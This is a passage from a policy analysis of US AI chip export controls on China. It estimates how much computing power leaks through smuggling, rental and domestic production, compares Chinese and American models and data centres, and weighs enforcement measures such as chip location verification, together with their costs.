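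Three more assumptions are necessary. The first is that only 15 million of the world's 20 million H100e would have been available to Chinese companies, since Google and Amazon mostly reserve the accelerators they design for use in their own data centres. The second is that every rented chip replaces one that a Chinese company would otherwise have bought. This overstates the leakage, because ByteDance would probably have rented some chips abroad anyway to serve TikTok's users. The third is the share of Chinese chip production that the controls caused, since only that share offsets them. It is zero in the low-leakage case and half in the high-leakage case.

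| H100e | Low-leakage case | High-leakage case |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed Chinese share of purchases | 25% | 15% |
| Purchases without controls | 3,750,000 | 2,250,000 |
| Bought before the controls | 63,000 | 63,000 |
| Withheld | 3,687,000 | 2,187,000 |
| Regained as chips designed around the limits | 400,000 (11%) | 400,000 (18%) |
| Regained by smuggling | 452,000 (12%) | 452,000 (21%) |
| Regained by renting | 1,026,000 (28%) | 1,026,000 (47%) |
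| Regained through extra Chinese production | 0 | 452,000 (21%) |
| Total regained | 1,878,000 (51%) | 2,330,000 (107%) |

In the low-leakage case, the controls reduced China's computing power by about 1.8 million H100e. In the high-leakage case, Chinese companies ended up with slightly more computing power than they would have bought without the controls. The estimates for each route are also uncertain. If the amounts of smuggled and rented chips are at the low ends of their ranges, the 51 percent falls to 32 percent.

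High chip prices in China are a good reason to doubt the high-leakage case. Resellers there have charged up to twice the server maker's price for restricted chips, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if they had already replaced everything the controls withheld. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make computing about 60 percent more expensive in China. At that price, a fixed budget would buy about 63 percent as much computing as it would without the controls (1 ÷ 1.6).

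On the other hand, a constant 25 percent share may overstate how much money Chinese companies have. American cloud companies have increased their spending enormously since 2022, and Chan, in written testimony to the House select committee on China, lists much weaker access to capital among the reasons Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, have less computing power. But in July 2024 DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, blamed the chip bans, saying "Money has never been the problem for us", as TIME reports. The largest Chinese companies can evidently pay, since ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than $35 billion of weaker Nvidia cards in 2026, but smaller laboratories may not be able to.

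A middle case assumes that China would have bought 20 percent of the available chips and that the controls caused a quarter of Chinese production. Chinese companies would then have regained about 72 percent of what the controls withheld. That seems the most reasonable single figure, though a different assumption about China's share could easily move it by 15 points.

### New chips each year

China holds about one-seventh of the world's accumulated stock of AI chips, but that includes chips from the years when it could still buy A100s and H800s legally. The gap in new supply is wider. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

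Other routes close only part of that gap. The table gives a rough total of what Chinese companies will add to their own stock in 2026.

| Source | H100e added in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made | 1,100,000 | Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei, scaled up to all Chinese makers |
| Smuggled | 480,000 | Assumes the same amount as in 2025 |
| Licensed H200s | 100,000 | Nvidia's sales for one quarter, at an assumed $25,000 a chip |
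| Total | 1,680,000 | |

Nvidia alone will ship about 23 million H100e in the same year, more than ChinaTalk's world total. China's additions equal about 7 percent of Nvidia's shipments, half of China's share of the existing stock. If Chinese companies rented no more than before, their share of the world total would fall from 14 percent to about 10 percent by the end of 2026, even without counting the chips that Google and Amazon add.

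Renting could have reversed this. In October 2026 ServerNews relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that rented computing would grow from about 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That increase would exceed everything in the table. The report came out three weeks before the remote-access rule, which may prevent much of that growth.

Sales of H200s have fallen far short of what both sides of the debate expected. TIME cited a calculation that the January 2026 rules could let Chinese companies buy 890,000, more than twice what Chinese chipmakers would produce that year. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. The 100,000 in the table are about a ninth of the 890,000. Even if China admits the 600,000 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, its additions for the year would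 reach only about 10 percent of Nvidia's output.

The forecast of Chinese production was also wrong, but it was too low. It put output at fewer than 445,000 chips, less than a third of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI now expects from Huawei alone. Many of those 1.5 million have slow memory, but the error shows how quickly estimates of Chinese supply go out of date.

Chinese demand is absorbing all the extra output. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it can't make enough for China. This helps Washington with its newer aim of selling American AI systems abroad, since customers in the Gulf or South-East Asia have no large Chinese supplier to turn to.

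### Counting from the demand side

Nick Corvino's demand-side estimate for ChinaTalk found that serving all of China's AI users takes about 237,000 H100 equivalents running continuously. Companies calling models from their own software account for the largest share, at 50,000. Some 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 in total, because each sends a few short questions a day.

Chips that serve users are never all busy at once, so he divided the 237,000 by 55 percent to get 431,000. For training, he started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, raised that by half because he suspects Chinese laboratories understate their use, and added up the likely runs of about 20 organisations. The total was 298 million H100e-hours a year, which would take 128,000 H100e running at 80 percent utilisation for four months. Serving and training together therefore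 require about 558,000 H100e.

He then divided by 20 percent, his estimate of the share of China's fleet working at any moment, and got ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. A share of 30 percent would give 1.9 million, and 10 percent would give 5.6 million.

The last step counts idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips waiting for users and training clusters that stand idle for eight months of the year. On average, 237,000 chips are working to serve users and about 34,000 to train models (298 million hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year), or 271,000 in all. Dividing that by 20 percent gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure. The 20 percent could instead mean the share of chips that companies have installed and put to use, but then four in five would be unused in a country where buyers pay large premiums for more. The published figure's close match with the supply-side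 count therefore only weakly confirms that count.

Worldwide use of AI, measured in the tokens that models process, has grown about fivefold a year. Corvino calculates that the same growth in China would require the equivalent of 11 million H100 chips by the end of 2026. The supply from all routes will probably be less than half of that, so Chinese companies have to ration their chips, use smaller models or get more work out of each chip.

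### The largest sites

National totals are a poor measure of the size of the models a country can train, because a large training run needs its chips in one place. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the biggest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that it has about 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI site in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

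Cottier and Bye used satellite images to identify the type, size and number of cooling units on each building. From these they estimated how much heat the building could remove, and so how much power its computers could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for dense AI servers, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Vapour over a cooling tower and blurred fan blades suggested that three were running. Cottier and Bye assumed that those three were filled with the Ascend chips Huawei was selling about four months before each one opened, which came to roughly 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.

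The method is weaker on the mix of chips, because satellite images do not show which chips a data centre contains. Still, an error large enough to close a fourteenfold gap is hardly possible. Colossus 2 alone has more computing power than all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count. Cottier and Bye searched broadly across China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

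Horinger is nevertheless large enough to train a serious model. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 accelerators, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* says needs checking. If the claim is true, a company can already train a very large model without Nvidia, though not necessarily one that matches the best. The CSIS paper also cites expert estimates that frontier training could need millions of chips by 2030, and no Chinese site is near that scale.

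*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies go on competing with one another. According to an estimate cited in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry. Complete pooling would therefore give China about as much as one American company, and less in practice because its chips are scattered over many sites.

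### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to ten months, depending on the test. Most measurements compare American models with open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the strongest of those are Chinese.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest estimate. It measures the time since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a Claude model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because it increases by a day every day until a better open model appears, so an estimate from a single date can be off by a month or more. To avoid this problem, Epoch AI averages over the period since January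 2026. It finds a lag of four months on its own index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Harder or less familiar tests show larger gaps. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. In the same analysis, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

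These figures leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and this applies to both countries. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the historian and analyst Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, close to the middle of the other estimates.

Chinese developers often blame a lack of computing power. In January 2026, several industry leaders played down hopes of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026), and Understanding AI's writer was convinced after visiting Beijing laboratories that shortages were holding them back. Executives have reason to say this, since it excuses a weaker product and may encourage Washington to relax the rules. But Patel and colleagues found that training on Huawei's chips had delayed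 DeepSeek's next model, and a company loses users when a release is late.

### Efficiency and borrowed progress

A lag of a few months seems small given the gap in computing power. Wang puts the American advantage at about 7 to 1 and Parrack at 9 to 1. Rented chips may explain part of the difference between the two estimates. If the United States has 75 percent of the world's 20 million H100e, as the AI Futures Project's shares imply, its advantage is 8 to 1 counting only the chips Chinese companies own, and 5 to 1 when the chips they rent are included.

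If the computing power behind the best models grows fourfold a year, a country with a seventh as much should be about 17 months behind, other things being equal. The measured lag is shorter on every test, so Chinese laboratories must be making up some of the difference in other ways.

One way is efficiency, and Chan describes a broad effort by Chinese laboratories to get more performance from limited hardware and make models cheaper to run. Patel and colleagues give two examples. A server can answer many users in one batch, so that each read of the model's weights from memory serves all of them. Operators can also process prompts and generate answers on separate machines, which suits Huawei's two versions of the 950. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or only 57 days on the company's 2,048 H800s.

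Efficiency weakens the controls only if American companies cannot copy it. The useful output of a country's chips is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the work each one does, so a method that doubles the work per chip for everyone leaves the ratio between the countries unchanged. Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, and an American laboratory that adopts one gains the same percentage on a much larger stock of chips. To cancel a sevenfold disadvantage, Chinese companies would need methods seven times as efficient that their competitors could not reproduce. Efficiency does help China reach any fixed level of ability sooner, which matters if Washington is worried about a particular dangerous capability rather than the size of its lead.

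Chinese developers also learn directly from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. This takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips as three American sources of China's recent progress, and reports that Washington and the American laboratories moved against all three in November 2026. Parekh expects the American lead to grow to nine months as a result. If distillation is as important as this suggests, the short lags of 2025 and 2026 partly reflected access to American models, so they are poor evidence that computing power does not matter.

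The lag also leaves out much of what computing power is used for. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that the United States would keep its advantage in total computing power. The prediction was too optimistic about China's models. The argument still holds, because even when two countries have equally good models, the one with more chips can run its model for more people and on more tasks. Parrack adds that companies can use spare chips to run AI researchers and experiments in parallel, so an advantage in computing would speed up progress. On this view, the yearly additions show better than benchmark scores whether the United States is keeping "as large a lead as possible".

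### Military use

None of these measures shows whether the controls have held back the Chinese military. Corvino allows 45,000 H100e for government surveillance, military-related work and industrial systems combined, and says he trusts this number least because military use of AI leaves almost no public trace. The military may need few chips, so it could have all it wants even if every estimate of smuggling is too high.

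The lag between models is not much help here either. The Chinese army can download Kimi K3.1 Pro as easily as anyone else, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. The army therefore need be no further behind in general language models than China's civilian companies. Chip counts and public benchmarks do not measure how far behind it is in the specialised systems that guide drones or analyse satellite images.

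## What would reduce the leakage, and at what cost?

Better checks on where chips go would mainly reduce smuggling, which probably gives Chinese companies less computing power than renting or domestic production does. Congress is close to passing such checks, along with new limits on the tools that allied companies sell to China. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills for the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last needed to attach three of them. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three bills have a good chance of becoming law, but none had done so by 5 December.

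| Measure | Leak it addresses | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act: location or inventory checks on exported AI chips | Diversion | In the defence package |
| Licences for AI chips going to five countries | Diversion | In force since 19 November |
| Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Remote access | In force for new shipments |
| Remote Access Security Act: export law applied to remote use | Remote access | Separate bill |
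| Cloud Security Act: voluntary reports of misuse by cloud companies | Remote access | Introduced in June 2026 |
| MATCH Act: allied limits on chipmaking tools and their servicing | Substitution | In the defence package |
| AI Overwatch Act: no sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Legal sales, remote access | In the defence package |

### Catching more smugglers

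BIS has little money to enforce export controls. In June 2025, CNAS put the bureau's total budget at $191 million. Only about $55 million a year went to enforcement, while smugglers had probably made $140 million from just three cases that journalists uncovered. The White House had asked Congress for a total bureau budget of $313 million for fiscal 2026.

How well fines deter smuggling depends heavily on the detection rate, as a rough calculation shows. The largest civil penalty is twice the value of the goods. Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $50 million, resells them for $100 million and faces a $100 million fine if caught. The trade is profitable on average unless BIS catches and fines at least half of such smugglers. If the servers sell for only $75 million, the break-even rate falls to a quarter. Epoch AI guesses that about a quarter of chip smuggling is discovered, but some of those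 cases are reported in the press without leading to a fine, and a shell company may have no money left to pay one. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but not for people who stay beyond the reach of US authorities.

Informants could raise the detection rate more cheaply than inspectors, because a large scheme needs brokers, freight agents and warehouse staff who know about it. CNAS recommends rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. For a fine as large as the one Applied Materials paid, the reward would be $25–76 million. In April 2025, senators introduced a bill to create such a programme.

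CNAS also wants chip companies to make their distributors check customers as carefully as the companies do, and to report these steps to BIS. BIS could use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership. The November licences give it some of that information for five countries, but they also add to its work. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) says the rule does not establish how much of the problem more licensing would solve, as opposed to better enforcement of existing controls.

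The Information reported that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to hand over lists of their customers before it allocates chips (relayed in Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Nvidia declined to comment. A customer list should help to find Chinese tenants, but a front company can fake one, as smugglers allegedly faked customers in Thailand.

### Measuring where a chip is

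The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips that can show whether someone has diverted them. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That version lets Commerce choose the mechanism, and periodic inspections alone would be enough. Rehman sensibly argues that inspections should be random, since an owner who knows the date can prepare, as the dummy servers in the Supermicro case illustrate. The bill would also allow company attestations, but these would add little because smugglers already make false statements.

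The most demanding option is to have the chip respond to a signal. "Landmark" servers at known places send messages to the chip over the network, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the landmark measures the delay. Satellite positioning is unsuitable because its signals often cannot get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

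Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways. The greatest possible distance is therefore

distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot pass for one in Malaysia. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because the chip may be far away or nearby on a congested network.

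Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That corresponds to a timing error of about a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour, or Singapore from the nearest part of Johor.

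Even a perfectly accurate version of the method would have limits. A server that is switched off or still in its box sends no reply, so the method could not have shown whether Megaspeed's missing chips were in storage or in China. Each chip also proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could have another machine near the landmark answer in the chip's place. Above all, a chip may be where it should be while a Chinese company is using it remotely. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* correctly argues that a chip's location means something only in context. It also argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, but that claim now looks doubtful.

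Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is already a tool of this kind. It combines network delay with other server data and covers more than 100,000 processors, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is less than 2 percent of the number Nvidia will ship in 2026 alone. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia said on 30 November it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software. The company gave no starting date.

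Cost estimates have risen as the plans became more thorough. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early think-tank proposal, estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It recommends network checks backed by physical inspections. One body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often the chip changes hands, and an independent company would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks the system's shortcomings have had too little attention.

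If these measures together halved smuggling from its 2025 level, Chinese companies would lose about 240,000 H100e a year, or about 14 percent of what they will add to their own stock in 2026. That would be a useful gain for a fairly cheap measure, though the bill applies to future shipments and would not affect chips already in China.

### Who would trust a chip that reports home?

Nvidia mainly objects to remote control. In August 2025 it wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A kill switch lets someone turn a chip off from a distance, whereas a location check only requires the chip to reply. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, responds that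 the text explicitly forbids kill switches. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the law as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip's functions, which leaves a manufacturer free to add one.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has also questioned whether tracking would work, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him in technical talks that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, but the launch of Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account.

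Beijing's objection is harder to resolve through engineering. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator called Nvidia to a meeting about "serious security issues" in the H20, saying that American experts had revealed tracking and remote shutdown functions in Nvidia's chips, according to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Nvidia denies that its chips have such shutdown functions. Even a harmless location check gives officials who want companies to buy from Huawei a reason to refuse American chips. Foreign buyers also cannot easily confirm that the software does only what Nvidia describes.

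This is a drawback for anyone who hopes to sell more to China. It matters much less for enforcement, because Beijing already rations the chips Washington licenses, and people who buy smuggled chips do so without asking for a guarantee. Buyers in the Gulf or South-East Asia may be a greater concern, since they could also dislike a chip that reports to an American company. Having an independent body run the system would help reassure them.

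### Knowing who rents

The November rule on remote access works only if data centres find out who their customers are. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes customer identification modelled on banking, in which a cloud company checks a customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. Ansari judges this technically simple for one provider, but a customer that one company rejects can spread its work over several others in different countries.

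One remedy is for cloud providers to count the chip-hours each customer uses and raise a warning as the total nears a limit. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Split evenly among four providers, that would be 700,000 hours at each, and perhaps none of them would notice. But delays between sites would badly slow such a run, so providers counting separately should catch large training runs more reliably than the many small rentals that are enough for answering users' questions.

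Cloud companies could also monitor how the chips are used. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but the tests involved customers who were not trying to hide anything. The method would also help little with the rule's exemption for recommender systems, since training them is AI training too.

The Remote Access Security Act would apply export law to remote use itself. It would cover data centres inside the United States, which the November rule appears to miss, and give the policy a stronger legal basis than a contestable reading of existing law. It is not one of the three bills in the defence package, although the AI Overwatch Act has its own provisions on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

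The Cloud Security Act is a milder proposal. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026 to let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). It would remove a legal worry for companies that want to report. But the largest tenants are often a provider's best customers, and a provider that doesn't want to lose one, such as ByteDance, wouldn't have to report it.

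### Tools, servicing and memory

After the United States restricted chipmaking equipment without its allies, other countries' sales of it to China rose well above what economists would otherwise have expected. Japan's rules followed nine months later, and deliveries under the old Dutch rules continued for almost fifteen months. The MATCH Act would shorten that delay by giving partner governments 150 days to align their controls on equipment from companies including ASML and Tokyo Electron.

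Five months is still a long warning, given how much HBM Samsung is thought to have rushed to China in a single month. Lithography machines take much longer to build than memory, so a rush within 150 days would mostly involve machines that customers had already ordered. A shorter period would reduce the rush further, but it would give Dutch and Japanese ministers less time to pass their own rules and make it more likely that the United States would have to impose its law on those countries' companies.

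Rules on servicing could matter more than rules on sales. A ban on new sales can't affect the equipment Chinese factories bought during the earlier delays, which is much of what they have, but those machines still need foreign parts and engineers. An earlier version of the bill banned servicing restricted tools in China. Negotiators softened it, so ASML would instead need American permission. SMIC's suppliers also needed permission after its listing, and BIS frequently gave it. A licence requirement gives Washington leverage if officials refuse some applications, and otherwise mainly produces paperwork. The requirement also gives Chinese factories another reason to learn to repair foreign machines or buy Chinese ones.

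Most of the leakage in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has already happened, because Huawei's foreign HBM comes mainly from its stockpile. Stopping all of this year's HBM smuggling would cut Huawei's total output by less than 5 percent. The obvious gap in the controls is the trade in partly assembled modules from third countries. Closing it would require defining the controlled item more broadly and getting help from the governments of the countries where the modules are assembled.

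Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT for HBM, and CXMT needs chipmaking tools to make more of it. Early controls on tools for memory plants would therefore limit Huawei's supply more than a long effort to stop HBM smuggling. Because CXMT is expanding through 2028, these controls would be most useful in the next two years.

### Law in Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore

American investigators cannot search a warehouse in Johor, so enforcement abroad depends heavily on local law. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of foreign companies that exporters need a permit to supply. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit, and 30 days' notice, to export American AI chips or move them through the country. Singapore prosecuted its $390 million server case as fraud, a charge that depends on whether someone lied to the supplier, not on whether the sale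 broke an American export rule.

Each of these measures has a familiar weakness. Taiwan's list would not have stopped Sophgo's order with TSMC, because the order did not name Huawei. Malaysia's permit rule depends on traders declaring their goods honestly, and smugglers have labelled servers as tea. The fraud law can be used only after the fraud has occurred. But the measures let local police and customs officers act on a tip without first deciding whether to enforce another country's policy. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over diverted servers in August 2026.

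The US government has responded with threats and new burdens. The November rule put Malaysia and Singapore on its list of five risky countries, and Bureaucracy Times notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for the choice. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from the country licence, so a Malaysian cloud company faces more paperwork than an American competitor in Malaysia. A government that tightens its own law and is still listed has less reason to tighten it again. An exemption for countries that meet a published standard would be a better incentive.

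### Selling more instead

Others would reduce the leakage by allowing more chip sales to China. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, argues that the controls have prompted China to pursue self-sufficiency while doing little to curb its AI sector. Supporters of selling argue that developers who can buy Nvidia chips keep writing software for them, which makes Huawei's chips harder to adopt, and that the revenue funds American research instead of Chinese. They also argue that sales deprive Chinese chipmakers of the demanding customers who help them find faults, eliminate the premium smugglers charge, and leave Washington with a supply it can threaten to cut off.

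President Trump adopted part of this argument in December 2025 when he told President Xi that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 (Fox Business, *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*). Democratic senators objected that the chips could help China's military and its cyberattacks, according to Newsday. Jensen Huang told the Senate that Nvidia has argued in its licence applications that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). That may be true of weapons in service, but Chinese institutions with military ties have bought restricted Nvidia chips through public tenders.

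The approved sales count against the policy, because Beijing refused most of the H200s and steered the rest towards training. The policy depends on Chinese companies deciding what they buy. They clearly want Nvidia's chips, but their government can keep them from becoming dependent on them.

Selling more chips to China would also do little to weaken Huawei at the moment, because Huawei has enough customers but too little memory to supply them. An extra H200 would therefore add to China's computing power without displacing an Ascend. It could lower the price of an Ascend, which would matter to Huawei's research budget after its recent 60 percent increase. The argument for selling will be stronger once Chinese makers have chips to spare, but Beijing will then have even more reason to protect them.

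None of this refutes the case for steady sales from the start, since Washington offered the H200 only after years of restrictions.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which would rule out a larger test of chip sales to China for now. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. At the recent pace of improvement, the best chips will be about twice as fast in 18 months, so selling Blackwell-class chips then would give up less of the US lead than selling them today.

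### What the controls cost

American companies' losses depend on whether they can sell the same goods to someone else. When Washington stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion and AMD about $800 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The charges were for inventory and purchase commitments on chips designed for China. A ban on Blackwell chips should cost less per chip for now, because Nvidia has more orders than it can fill and can sell those chips elsewhere. The cost per chip will rise if supply catches up with demand.

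Toolmakers have more Chinese revenue to lose. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year, while Nvidia tells investors to expect none from China. The MATCH Act would therefore put much of its cost on a Dutch company, though its main benefit is an American lead. The Dutch government has accepted such costs before, but the United States has to offer something in return if that cooperation is to last.

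China's retaliation could do more damage than the loss of any of these sales. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors, missiles and factory machines. Ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to affiliates in September 2025, Beijing announced sweeping new licence requirements for rare earth exports. Both governments suspended their measures in the truce that followed. The retaliation worked, in that the Entity List again leaves out affiliates that BIS has not named. The American suspension ends on 10 January 2027, soon after Congress is likely to vote on the defence bill. Beijing has already denounced the three chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026: *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

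The risk of retaliation is a reason to choose measures carefully and to prepare, for instance by stockpiling rare earths first. Location checks and a larger BIS budget would not block any purchase China can now lawfully make, so they should provoke less retaliation than the MATCH Act. They also address the smaller leakage routes.

Frequent rule changes create further problems. Chinese buyers have learned to stockpile whenever Washington debates a rule. The brief ban on the H20 cost Nvidia money and made Beijing trust American suppliers less, but it was too short to deprive anyone of much computing power. A cut-off that takes effect the day it is announced, with allied governments already in agreement, leaves no time for stockpiling. Arranging one would take months of quiet negotiation, which is difficult when Congress writes the rules in public.
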